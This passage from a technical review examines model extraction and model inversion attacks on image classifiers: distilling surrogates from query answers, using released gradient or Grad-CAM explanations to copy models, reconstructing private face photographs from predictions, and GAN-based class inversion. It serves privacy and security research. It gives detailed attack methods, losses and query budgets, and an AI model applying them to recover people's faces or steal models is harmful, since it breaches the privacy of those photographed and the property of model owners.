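If the emotion service returned only its six probabilities, the attacker would have no map to feed into the inversion model, but they could compute one on a surrogate. How closely the surrogate's maps resemble the target's depends on how well the attacker trained the surrogate to imitate the target.

### Where the labels come from

The attacker can train the surrogate on their own labelled data for the same task, such as photographs marked as angry, sad or happy. This requires no queries to the target, so a query limit doesn't affect it. But the training also gives the surrogate no information about the target. If the target often mistakes fear for surprise, the surrogate will make the same mistake only if its own training data happen to produce it.

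The attacker can instead submit unlabelled photographs to the target and train the surrogate to reproduce the target's answers, including its mistakes. The same procedure is called distillation when a developer uses it to compress a large model (the teacher) into a small one (the student), and model extraction when an outsider uses it to copy somebody else's model. Labelling the photographs this way requires queries to the target rather than human work.

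The standard recipe comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. If $z^t$ and $z^s$ are the raw scores that the target and the surrogate give an input $x$, and $\sigma$ is softmax, the surrogate minimises

$$L = -T^2 \sum_x \sum_j \sigma_j\!\left(\frac{z^t}{T}\right) \log \sigma_j\!\left(\frac{z^s}{T}\right).$$

This loss is smallest when the two models give the same probabilities. The number $T$ is called the temperature. At $T=1$ the softmax gives the usual probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, so small differences between unlikely classes affect the loss more. The factor $T^2$ keeps the size of the training steps roughly constant as $T$ changes.

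An attacker can compute the exact flattened probabilities in the formula without seeing the raw scores, by raising each published probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. This works because the logarithm of a probability differs from the raw score only by a constant that is the same for every class. For example, 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001 become 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08 at a temperature of 4. If the service rounded to two decimal places, it would publish 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00, and the attacker could recover nothing from the zeros.

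### What a probability vector adds to a label

For example, a service might classify photographs as angry, disgusted or happy. For one photograph, the target outputs probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, and the half-trained surrogate outputs 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. At $T=1$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the surrogate's raw scores is the surrogate's probability for that class minus the target's.

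If the attacker learns only the label "angry", the training target is 1, 0 and 0, and the derivatives are −0.40, 0.20 and 0.20. Training raises the score for anger and lowers the other two equally. With the full vector, the derivatives are 0, −0.18 and 0.18, so training raises the score for disgust, lowers the score for happiness and doesn't change the score for anger. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that a photograph with high probabilities for two classes probably lies near the boundary between them. The label alone doesn't show which boundary is close.

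This extra information can even make up for classes missing from the training data. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's flattened probabilities. When they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, it made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of the errors occurred because the network's bias for the 3 class was far too low. After the researchers raised it, the network recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave that class for other digits.

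An attacker whose photographs include no disgusted faces could benefit in the same way. They might not match the 98.6%, because Hinton and colleagues chose the correction that gave the best test score, and an attacker without examples of the missing class would have to guess the correction.

### The assumption behind surrogate explanations

Zhao and colleagues trained their surrogate on the attacker's own dataset. They justify this with a one-line, unproven claim that as the attacker's data approach the target's data, the surrogate approaches the target, and the surrogate's explanations approach the target's.

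The data condition was easy to satisfy in their experiments because the attacker's photographs and the target's were two halves of one collection. But models trained on identical data can still differ. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech recognisers with the same architecture and procedure, varying only their random starting values. Averaging the ten models' predictions raised accuracy on short frames of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%, which could not have happened if they had all learned the same function.

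Training the surrogate on the target's answers would match it to the target more directly, and this attacker would need no extra queries to do so. They already submit every auxiliary photograph to the target to train the inversion model, so they already have the target's answers.

### How released explanations speed up imitation

When a service does release explanations, an attacker can use them to copy the model with far fewer queries. For a linear model, one input gradient gives all the weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs,

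$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0),$$

where each of the $h$ hidden units is active only when $A_i \cdot x$ is positive. Between the points where a unit becomes active or inactive, the function is linear and its gradient is constant. The attack picks a random line through the space of inputs and requests gradients along it. If the gradient differs between two points, a unit must have changed state somewhere between them, and a binary search narrows down the place. The gradient jumps there by exactly $w_iA_i$ or $-w_iA_i$, which gives away all of that unit's weights at once, up to sign. After $h$ such searches the attacker knows every unit, and a further $2h$ ordinary queries settle the signs.

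The total number of queries grows roughly as $h \log h$ and does not depend on the number of pixels. With predictions alone, it must grow at least as fast as the number of pixels times $h$. The proof requires the vectors $A_i$ to be linearly independent, so it covers only networks with no more hidden units than inputs. It also does not extend to deeper networks.

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained a surrogate $\hat f$ to match the target's gradients as well as its predictions, by minimising

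$$\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \hat f(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \ell(x),$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss on the predictions and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Against a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, the surrogate reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries for predictions alone. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, the saving in reaching 75% accuracy was only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients with SmoothGrad, which averages them over noisy copies of the input, made practically no difference to the attack.

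Attackers need fewer queries with gradients partly because each answer contains more numbers. A gradient for an MNIST digit has 784 numbers, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840, while a thousand ten-class probability vectors contain 10,000. The attacker gets a similar quantity of data from a hundredth of the calls, which makes copying harder to detect by counting calls.

MEGEX uses gradient explanations to help an attacker who has no suitable images. The attacker trains a generator to produce artificial query images for which the surrogate and the target give different outputs. Improving the generator requires the target's gradients, which earlier attacks estimated with large numbers of additional queries. MEGEX takes them from the released explanations instead. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the baseline attack needed 20 million queries to produce a CIFAR-10 surrogate with 81.13%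 accuracy, while MEGEX reached the same accuracy with 2.5 million queries and 91.61% with the full 20 million. At the 70 milliseconds per query that Fredrikson and colleagues assumed for their face attack, 2.5 million queries would take about two days and 20 million about sixteen. A determined attacker could manage either, though the operator of a paid service would probably notice both.

Services often process gradients to make them easier to read. A later paper by Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022), also titled *MEGEX*, extended the attack to one processing method, Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Oksuz and colleagues report that processed gradients worked well on clothing images and photographed house numbers but less well on CIFAR-10. Training the generator requires the gradient at the image it has just produced, which an average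 over other images only roughly approximates.

Yan, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards explainable model extraction attacks*, designed a surrogate that predicts both the target's class and its explanation. The network has a shared part followed by a branch for each task, and the attacker trains both branches on the target's answers. Compared with training on predictions alone, this raised accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. The gains on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were small because predictions alone already produce a good copy there.

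### When the target releases no explanation

An attacker can also extract explanations from a target that doesn't offer any. *Explanation leaks* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presented XaMEA, an attack that combines predictions with explanation maps and includes variants for targets that release only predictions. Oksuz and colleagues found that explanations derived by the attacker provided part of the advantage that released ones do.

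*Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) describes a method that estimates gradients by dividing a photograph into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels, then altering one patch at a time and recording how the prediction changes. With 100 patches, about 100 queries produce a coarse saliency map. Because raw gradients are noisy, the method then discards extreme values and normalises the rest. Estimating a gradient pixel by pixel would take thousands of queries per photograph, and the altered images would look like an attack to a monitoring system.

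A map obtained this way contains new information about the target because the attacker queried the target to get it, whereas a map computed on a surrogate contains only what the surrogate has learned. If the surrogate relies on different parts of the face than the target does, its maps will be wrong, however good its predictions are.

### Agreement on predictions and agreement on maps

The usual measure of agreement on outputs is the share of inputs for which both models give the same top class:

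$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max f(x_i) = \arg\max \hat f(x_i)\big].$$

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, also compare the full probability vectors, which is stricter than comparing only the predicted labels. They warn that agreement can be high without any imitation. If one model is right on 75% of inputs and another is right on 95% of the same inputs, they must agree on at least 70%. To find out how much of the agreement comes from imitation, they train a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher and check whether it agrees with the first teacher just as often.

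Agreement on explanations can be defined in the same spirit, as the average correlation $\rho$ between the two models' maps for the same input and class:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho\big(E_f(x_i),\, E_{\hat f}(x_i)\big).$$

This number also needs a baseline. With cropped portraits, nearly every map highlights the middle of the picture, so the maps of two unrelated models would correlate to some extent. The unrelated teacher would serve as a control here too.

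Two models can make identical predictions on the available data but produce completely different explanation maps. Suppose that in every available photograph, a smile raises both corners of the mouth by the same amount. The target scores happiness by the height of the left corner, $f(x) = x_1$, and the surrogate by the height of the right corner, $\hat f(x) = x_2$. Their scores match on every photograph, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the target's map highlights only the left corner and the surrogate's only the right. More photographs of symmetric smiles would not reveal the difference, but a photograph of a lopsided smile or a single gradient query would.

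Even a surrogate whose outputs are close to the target's everywhere can have the wrong gradients. Adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by as much as 1. Two differentiable functions that are exactly equal throughout a region have equal gradients there, but a surrogate only approximates the target.

Grad-CAM maps can differ even between networks that compute the same function, because the method uses the internal feature maps. For example, one network's last convolutional layer could shift every feature map one cell to the left, with the next layer's weights rearranged to compensate. The predictions would be unchanged apart from effects at the border, but the Grad-CAM map would move one cell to the left, which is eight pixels of the photograph in the emotion classifier.

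### What measurements on real networks suggest

Matching a target's predictions closely is itself hard. Stanton and colleagues gave their students advantages that an attacker rarely has, including the teacher's architecture and full probability vectors. This worked well with a small network. The teacher was trained on only 200 digits and was right about 85% of the time. Students trained on its outputs for the 60,000 MNIST training digits and up to 698,000 other handwritten characters agreed with it on over 99% of test digits, so they must have copied nearly all of its mistakes.

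With a 56-layer ResNet on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, agreement stayed far below 99%, even after the researchers added artificial images to the training data. They found similar gaps with VGG networks, on ImageNet and in classifying film reviews, and making the student larger hardly helped. They attributed much of the failure to optimisation, meaning that training did not make the student match the teacher even on the training images. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always fell short of 100%. Zhao and colleagues' targets have two to four convolutional layers, which makes them closer to the small digit network than to the ResNet. A distilled surrogate might therefore match them well, but that would be little evidence that one could match a large deployed model.

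Direct evidence about the maps is scarcer. Oksuz and colleagues note that only a minority of extraction studies measure how similar the target's and the surrogate's explanations are. Milli and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained surrogates with a loss that includes a gradient term, which cut the number of queries by a factor of ten to a thousand. The term would have been close to zero and added little if surrogates trained on predictions already had the right gradients, so surrogates trained on a few predictions must have had quite different gradients. This argument weakens as the number of queries grows, because on MNIST, surrogates trained on predictions alone eventually reach the same accuracy.

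Zhao and colleagues also tested an inversion model that received the surrogate's own map of the private photograph, which a real attacker could not compute. It did better than the prediction-only attack but worse than an inversion model with the target's map, which suggests that the two models' maps differed. The gap in performance doesn't measure how different the maps were, since a map can highlight other parts of the face than the target's map does and still help to reconstruct it.

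*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* distinguishes agreement between two models' outputs from alignment of their internal features, and suggests that good alignment may cause good agreement. Feature alignment is what matters for Grad-CAM, but an attacker who sees only outputs can't measure it. The surrogate's accuracy is a poor substitute for that measurement. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher, and on two sets of arithmetic problems the more accurate students tended to agree with the teacher less. How closely a student followed its teacher's reasoning varied with model size and distillation method.

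Allana and colleagues note that a surrogate which approximates a model badly gives less useful explanations of it. But a surrogate that approximates the model well doesn't necessarily give useful explanations, as the example of the two corners of the mouth shows. An attacker who needs maps like the target's should train on the target's maps if they can get any. Otherwise, they should treat the surrogate's maps as a guess whose accuracy they can't check from predictions.

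### Mismatched data, architecture and query budget

Extraction is very inefficient when the attacker lacks data like the target's, a problem that *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) aims to reduce. Explanations help most when the attacker's data is worst. Milli and colleagues tested an extreme case by submitting random noise instead of images. On the MNIST convolutional network, 10,000 ordinary queries produced a surrogate with 71% accuracy, while 10 gradient queries produced one with 84%. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached only 11% after 10,000 ordinary queries, barely better than guessing among ten classes, but 50% after 10 gradient queries.

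The target's training images are not ideal either. In an experiment on part of CIFAR-100, Stanton and colleagues found that students distilled on the teacher's training images were more accurate than students distilled on fresh images, but agreed less with the teacher. Using both sets worked best. Similarly, Yang, Chang and Liang had earlier found that a target's training images alone are poor material for training an inversion model. The network's unusually high confidence on those images may explain both results.

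Architecture has a less regular effect. Gradients helped more when the surrogate was more complex than the target. They cut the queries about a hundredfold when Milli and colleagues used a two-layer network to copy a one-layer one, but only about tenfold, at first, when they used a one-layer network to copy a two-layer one. The pattern is harder to interpret with larger networks. Gradients gave a tenfold saving when VGG11 imitated ResNet-18 and very little when ResNet-18 imitated VGG11. Grad-CAM maps also vary in size with the network, which is a problem for an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture. If the target's last layer has a 7-by-7 grid and the surrogate's has 14 by 14, the attacker has to resize one of the maps before comparing them.

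The query budget depends mostly on the attacker's data. Zhao and colleagues trained their inversion model on about 9,650 laboratory photographs of faces, with one query each, whereas MEGEX started with no images and needed millions of queries, even with access to gradients. Published budgets are not always comparable, because a single request for an explanation can make the service run its model many times. Some explanation methods repeatedly alter the input and observe the prediction, much as the superpixel attack does. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state whether they count requests or model runs, and to report agreement as a curve over the number of queries instead of a single final score.

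## Attention transfer against targets that give no explanations

If the service releases no explanations, a stolen record contains only a prediction. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a network to estimate the surrogate's map from that prediction. They adapted the idea from a method for training small image classifiers.

### Matching a teacher's attention maps

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, wanted a small student network to classify images nearly as well as a larger teacher. Distillation makes the student match the teacher's probabilities. They added a loss that makes the student respond to the same parts of the image. An attention map, in their sense, is a grid showing where in the image a layer responds most strongly. To compute it, they squared the values in the layer's $C$ feature maps and added the maps together cell by cell:

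$$F(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |A_i|^2 .$$

Unlike Grad-CAM, this map uses no gradients and does not refer to a particular class. The student then minimises

$$L_{\text{class}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j \left\lVert \frac{Q_S^j}{\lVert Q_S^j\rVert_2} - \frac{Q_T^j}{\lVert Q_T^j\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2 ,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $Q_S^j$ and $Q_T^j$ are the student's and teacher's maps at the $j$-th pair of layers, written as vectors, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the map term. Dividing each map by its length removes its overall strength, so only the pattern has to match.

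On CIFAR-10, attention transfer lowered one student's error from 8.77% to 7.93%, with a teacher at 6.31%. Training the student to match the teacher's full set of feature maps, instead of their sum, lowered the error only to 8.51%, so a coarse summary of the maps can be a better training target than the maps themselves. On ImageNet, attention transfer lowered a ResNet-18's error from 30.4% to 29.3%.

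Once trained, the student classifies images without the teacher. It receives the same photograph an ordinary network would, and the whole gain comes from better weights.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis also trained a small network to match its teacher's gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels. This cut the small network's error from 13.5% to 12.1%, but two penalties that involved no teacher did about as well. Keeping the gradients small gave 12.5%, and requiring a mirrored image to produce a mirrored gradient map gave 11.8%. These are single runs, so the differences among the three methods may be noise. Still, the results suggest that constraining a network's maps can improve it without any knowledge from another model.

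### Training the attack and using it

The attack needs a surrogate $\hat f$ and two further networks. The explanation inversion network $g$ turns a prediction into a map, and the inversion model $h$ turns a prediction and a map into an image. The attacker trains them as follows:

1. Send each auxiliary photograph $x$ to the target $f$ and store the prediction $f(x)$.
2. Run the same photograph through the surrogate and compute its saliency map $E_{\hat f}(x)$, which was a Grad-CAM map in the experiments.
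3. Train $g$ to predict that map from $f(x)$.
4. Train $h$ to rebuild the photograph from $f(x)$ and the predicted map $g(f(x))$.

To invert a stolen prediction $o$, the attacker computes the reconstructed explanation $g(o)$ and then the image $h(o, g(o))$. This step uses neither the target nor the surrogate, so the attacker could delete the surrogate after training.

The training minimises two losses:

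$$L_E = \sum_x \big\lVert g(f(x)) - E_{\hat f}(x) \big\rVert^2, \qquad L_r = \sum_x \big\lVert h\big(f(x),\, g(f(x))\big) - x \big\rVert^2 .$$

$L_E$ pushes each cell of the grid passed between the two networks to estimate how much the surrogate would rely on that part of the photograph. Without $L_E$, the grid could hold any values that helped $h$. $L_r$ constrains only the final image, using the same squared error as the prediction-only attack. Because $h$ trains on reconstructed maps, it learns to work with the imperfect maps it will receive during the attack.

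Zhao and colleagues write that training involves both losses, but don't give their weights. The weights matter if the image loss also adjusts $g$. In that case, weighting $L_r$ more heavily relative to $L_E$ would let the grid drift further from the surrogate's maps towards whatever improves the image.

Squared error has the same averaging effect on $g$ as on the reconstructed faces. If the surrogate relies on the mouth in half of the photographs that share a prediction and on the eyes in the other half, the reconstructed map highlights both at half strength. The student network of Zagoruyko and Komodakis had an easier task because it received the image as input while it learned where to respond, whereas the explanation inversion network receives only the target's scores.

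### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues compared four inputs to the inversion model. All the versions with a map used the combined U-Net design. The table lists the inputs from least to most successful.

| Input to the inversion model | What the attacker must have |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | The stolen prediction |
| Prediction and reconstructed surrogate map | The stolen prediction |
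| Prediction and true surrogate map | The stolen prediction and the private photograph |
| Prediction and the target's own map | The stolen prediction and an explanation released by the service |

The attacker cannot compute the true surrogate map, because that requires the private photograph. Zhao and colleagues use the map only as an upper bound, to show what the attack could do if $g$ made no mistakes. Training cannot eliminate those mistakes in general, because two photographs with the same prediction can have different surrogate maps.

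The reconstructed map raised attack accuracy to as much as 2.15 times the prediction-only level. The paper does not report the dataset or the underlying rates for this figure. The dataset is probably one of the two sets of faces, because predictions alone achieve far more than 47% accuracy on the handwritten digits, and 2.15 times that would exceed 100%. As a rough illustration, 2.15 times the 2.2% that Jeong and colleagues measured on CelebA is 4.7%, or about one reconstruction in 21.

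The targets in this comparison identify people in the laboratory photographs, celebrities or digits. None predicts emotions, so the comparison does not test this attack on the emotion service. The gain from maps computed from that service's six scores is very unlikely to match the 33-fold gain from the maps it released.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked a CelebA target using photographs from FaceScrub. The reconstructed map still helped, but less than when the attacker trained on CelebA. The chart compares both attacks with a single prediction-only baseline, which can share training photographs with at most one of them. If the baseline was trained on CelebA, the FaceScrub attack beat it despite using less suitable photographs. If it was trained on FaceScrub, part of the CelebA attack's larger gain comes from better photographs rather than from the map.

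A mismatch may affect the surrogate more than the inversion model. A surrogate trained on FaceScrub's own labels has different people as its classes, so its map for a CelebA portrait shows why the portrait resembles some other celebrity. The map may still pick out the eyes and mouth, but it doesn't explain the target's decision. Training the surrogate on the target's predictions would avoid this problem.

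The results were similar on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. The attack did better with the reconstructed map than with the prediction alone, but not as well as with the target's map. There is less to gain on this dataset, since Jeong and colleagues found that even the target's own Grad-CAM map raised attack accuracy by only a third.

### A map without new information

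Because the attacker computes the reconstructed map from the prediction, the pair $(o, g(o))$ narrows down the possible photographs no further than $o$ alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid o,\, g(o)] = \mathbb{E}[x \mid o] .$$

The earlier formula for how much an explanation can reduce the smallest achievable squared error therefore gives a reduction of zero. Adding $g(o)$ also does not help name the person, because the best guess from $o$ and $g(o)$ is the same as the best guess from $o$ alone. The network $g$ contains knowledge from the auxiliary photographs and the surrogate, but that knowledge is about faces and predictions in general and is the same whichever record the attacker steals.

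The gain must therefore come from a better-trained attack. Zhao and colleagues similarly credit attention transfer with producing "more knowledgeable attack models". An ideal attack network that uses only predictions would not benefit, but a real one learns from limited data and may perform much worse than the ideal.

The CelebA experiment shows how an intermediate map could help. The attacker trained on about 12,000 photographs of 1,000 people, or about 12 per person. Suppose faces appear in ten typical positions in the frame, and the prediction contains enough information to tell which. A network that learned each person separately would have about 12 examples from which to learn both the face's position and the values of 65,536 pixels. If $g$ first learns to sort the predictions into ten kinds of map, $h$ has about 1,200 examples of each kind. The random error in an average shrinks with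 the square root of the number of examples, so having 100 times as many would reduce it to a tenth. Real networks already share some of what they learn between people, so the benefit would be smaller.

This argument also changes how to read the results for explanations that a service does release. Zhao and colleagues report that the reconstructed map did only slightly worse than the target's own map. If the 2.15-fold increase refers to CelebA, where the target's map gave a 2.4-fold increase, the reconstructed map achieved about 82% (1.15/1.4) of the same gain without containing any new information.

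In that case, an attacker could have obtained most of the apparent leak from the prediction, without the released map. On these identity tasks, the reconstructed-map attack is a fairer baseline than the simple prediction-only network for measuring how much the released map adds to leakage, because it has a similar inversion model and needs no released explanation. Against that baseline, a released Grad-CAM map leaks much less than the published ratio suggests. Better training alone can hardly explain the emotion results, however, where the gain is much larger and the baseline is near chance.

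### Whether a better prediction-only network would do as well

If the gain comes from training, a different improvement to training might produce it without maps. Zhao and colleagues' comparison does not rule this out, because the two attacks differ in other ways besides the map.

One difference is that the combined U-Net design has about 1.5 to 2 times as many weights as the prediction-only network, based on the layer sizes published for the laboratory faces. The exact ratio depends on how the bypass connections join the main network. The explanation inversion network adds more weights. Extra weights don't guarantee better reconstructions, especially with so few training photographs, but the experiment includes no prediction-only network of the same size for comparison.

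The attacks may also learn from different data. If the surrogate trains on labelled photographs, its maps reflect which parts of a face distinguish one person from another, but the prediction-only network never receives those labels. The attacks then differ in both their method and what Oksuz and colleagues call the attacker's auxiliary knowledge, which should have stayed fixed.

Another candidate is the loss. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, kept the inversion network and the prediction-only input of Yang and colleagues and changed only the training. They first distilled the target into a surrogate. They then penalised any reconstruction that the surrogate classified differently from the original photograph:

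$$L = \sum_x \Big[\, \lVert h(f(x)) - x \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat f(h(f(x))),\, f(x)\big) \Big],$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between the surrogate's prediction for the reconstruction and the target's prediction for the original. The surrogate is needed here because the attacker cannot compute gradients through the target.

They trained the target on 100 people from FaceScrub and the attack on 100 others. The additional loss made the reconstructions easier to identify, raising attack accuracy from 12.4% to 20.4%, but they matched the originals slightly less closely, with pixel error rising from 0.203 to 0.211. Squared error gives more weight to features that cover many pixels with large differences in brightness, whereas a classifier may depend on small details around the eyes. An attack that reproduces those details better can identify more people from the same predictions.

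Zhou and colleagues then added adversarial examples, photographs altered just enough to change the target's prediction. Each one gives the inversion model two nearly identical images with very different predictions, from which it learns what details matter. Attack accuracy reached 31.7%, 2.6 times the original rate, while pixel error rose to 0.240. Producing these examples takes many queries to the target, but the attacker can use the surrogate instead, which needed no additional queries and gave an accuracy between 26.3% and 33.3%, depending on the settings.

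On the digits, the surrogate loss raised attack accuracy from 72.5% to 90.4%, and the adversarial examples raised it to 94.1%. The attacker had trained only on the digits 5 to 9, while the target recognised 0 to 4.

The gain from 12.4% to 31.7% is proportionally larger than the 2.15-fold gain from reconstructed maps, but the two were measured on different targets and photographs, with different evaluation classifiers, so they don't show which method is stronger. Both results suggest that an attacker can roughly double the success of a prediction-only network by training it differently, without enlarging it. Both methods use a surrogate, and its value to the attacker may have little to do with which parts of an image it attends to.

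These rates depend heavily on the choice of judge. The full attack scored about 32% with a judge whose architecture differed from the surrogate's, and 55.2% with a judge of the same type as the surrogate. The original attack scored 12.4% and 25.4% with the same two judges. The full attack therefore did better with both, but the higher rates are probably due in part to features that suit one type of network more than they resemble the person.

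Zhou and colleagues left the attack by Zhao and colleagues out of their comparison. They argued that it requires explanations from the target and cannot be adapted to targets whose task is the same as the attacker's, such as identifying people. Neither reason applies to the reconstructed-map version. It requires no explanations, and its published tests use targets that share the attacker's task, so a direct comparison would have been possible.

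Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) achieved a much larger gain in *Prediction Exposes Your Face*. They trained an encoder to turn a prediction into the internal code of StyleGAN, a network already trained to generate realistic faces. Like Yang and colleagues, they fed in the logarithms of the probabilities. Against three face recognisers trained on CelebA, their attack accuracy was 71.5% to 86.5%, compared with 4.1% to 11.1% for the simple network of Yang and colleagues.

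This attack inverts a class, so it does not reconstruct the photograph behind a stolen record. The attacker picks a person, finds public photographs of other people that the target mistakes for that person, and averages the codes that the encoder produces from the target's predictions for those photographs. Liu and colleagues found it difficult to achieve high attack accuracy with a single prediction. Their result shows how weak the simple network is as a baseline, but not how much a better network could recover from one record.

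Their tests of separate components again suggest that the choice of loss matters. In a harder setting, with attacker photographs from another collection, the complete method reached 49%, but only 3% without the loss that compares the two faces using a separate, pretrained face recogniser. An attacker who trains on pixel error alone may miss most of what the prediction contains about identity, although the pretrained recogniser also adds knowledge that a small attack network would otherwise have to learn.

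### A control for the missing comparison

To test whether surrogate maps cause the gain, researchers would have to keep the two attack networks unchanged and vary only what $g$ learns to predict. They should compare each version below with one trained on the true pairing of photographs and surrogate maps.

| What $g$ learns to predict | What an equally good result would mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing; only the image loss trains both networks | The extra layers explain the gain |
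| Surrogate maps shuffled among all photographs | The maps do not need to match the photographs |
| Surrogate maps shuffled among photographs with the same predicted class | An average map for each class is enough |
| A 16-by-16 thumbnail of the photograph | Any coarse picture helps, and the attacker needs no surrogate |

Shuffling the maps among all photographs is a weak control by itself. The shuffled maps have no connection to the predictions, so $g$ minimizes squared error by returning the same average map every time. The inversion model then receives a constant grid, which doesn't help it. If the true maps beat this control, that shows only that a grid that varies with the prediction is useful. Shuffling within a class keeps some of that variation, and the thumbnail keeps the layout of the photograph while removing anything specific to the surrogate's attention.

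Thumbnails are the most demanding comparison for saliency maps, because the attacker can make them by shrinking the auxiliary photographs, without labels or a second classifier. If thumbnails worked as well as saliency maps, attention transfer would be an instance of a familiar approach to image generation, in which a network produces the coarse layout before the detail.

All versions need the same photographs, labels and amount of tuning, and each should be run from several random starting points. The strongest prediction-only attack should also use the logarithms of the probabilities and a loss that favours recognisable faces. The evaluation classifier should have a different architecture from the surrogate.

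Repeating the comparison with more auxiliary photographs would test the information argument. If a benefit comes from learning on limited data, it should shrink as the data grow, and vanish for a network large and well trained enough to approach the ideal. The gain from a map released by the target can persist, because that map contains information that the prediction lacks.

The experiment would take little time and effort. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Noise Injector for Model Explanations (GNIME)*, published code that trains attacks on CelebA, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, both with the target's explanations and from predictions alone. They estimate that each scenario takes at most an hour. Their instructions list no version with a surrogate, but the code already includes the networks that would receive the surrogate's maps.

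### Replications and transformers

No independent replication of the reconstructed-map attack seems to exist. Allana and colleagues cite the result as evidence that attackers can misuse explanation methods even against models that provide no explanations, but their review contains no new experiments. The survey by Oksuz and colleagues lists no replications. The claim therefore rests on one group's experiments with small convolutional networks, published in 2021.

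Vision transformers are an obvious next target. They divide an image into patches and use attention modules to combine information from all of them. This attention is part of the model's computation, whereas a researcher computes a saliency map afterwards. A transformer surrogate that uses 16-pixel patches on a 224-by-224 photograph would give the attacker a 14-by-14 grid of attention values, about the size of the Grad-CAM maps in the 2021 experiments. This grid could replace the saliency map in $L_E$, but apparently no one has published a test of this.

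Related work suggests that transformers may leak more in other ways. *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?* (2022) compared them with convolutional networks under three kinds of privacy attack and found the transformers more vulnerable. It attributes part of the difference to attention modules, which process the entire image at once, whereas a convolutional filter processes a small neighbourhood. If a transformer's predictions therefore retain more of the photograph, every attack that starts from the prediction would benefit, with or without a reconstructed map.

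*Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) uses attention more directly, against models that give text answers about images. Some words in an answer depend heavily on the image and others hardly at all. The attack gives more weight to words with strong visual attention and updates these weights as the reconstruction improves. It reads the attention values from the model under attack, which a black-box attacker cannot do. An attacker with a surrogate could try to estimate them from the surrogate, but the same question would arise of whether the estimates improve on a well-trained attack without them.

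## Using the surrogate's gradients to recover training images

A surrogate can supply gradients for class inversion, as well as the saliency maps used in attention transfer. With these gradients, a black-box attacker avoids the weeks of queries that Fredrikson and colleagues estimated for a single face, and may need the target only to train the surrogate.

### Searching a generator's inputs

A search over raw pixels works poorly against deep networks. A 64-by-64 colour photograph has 12,288 values, and most combinations of them look like noise, including some that a classifier confidently assigns to a person. *The Secret Revealer* therefore restricted the search to pictures that an image generator can produce. The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to turn random codes into pictures while another, the discriminator, learns to tell these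 from real photographs. The attacker trains the GAN on public photographs, then looks for the code $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ the target $f$ most confidently assigns to person $y$:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \log P_f\big(y \mid G(z)\big), \qquad x^* = G(z^*).$$

The generator has learned what faces generally look like, so nearly every candidate is a plausible face. It also reduces how many numbers the attack must search over, often to 512 or fewer. In the standard tests, its training photographs show none of the people under attack, so any information specific to a victim has to come from the target model.

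By the chain rule, the gradient of this objective is a product:

$$\nabla_z \log P_f\big(y \mid G(z)\big) = J_G(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_x \log P_f(y \mid x)\Big|_{x = G(z)} .$$

$J_G(z)$ holds the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code, which the attacker can compute because they own the generator. The other factor depends on the target's gradients, so a surrogate attack replaces it with $\nabla_x \log P_{\hat f}(y \mid x)$, computed on the surrogate $\hat f$.

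*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) classifies model inversion attacks by the attacker's access to the target model. In white-box attacks, the attacker can see the model's architecture and parameters. The most restrictive setting is label-only, where each query returns just the most likely class. Having only labels makes it much harder to search for an image that resembles the victim, because a slightly closer likeness usually gets the same label as before.

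### Training the generator and the surrogate together

Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, built an attack called LOKT for this setting. They first tried submitting public photographs to the target, a recogniser of 1,000 people from CelebA, and training a surrogate on the labels. Some of those people resemble few public faces, so the surrogate had almost no examples of them, and attack accuracy was 5.9%. Adding altered copies of photographs to even out the classes raised accuracy to 9.6%.

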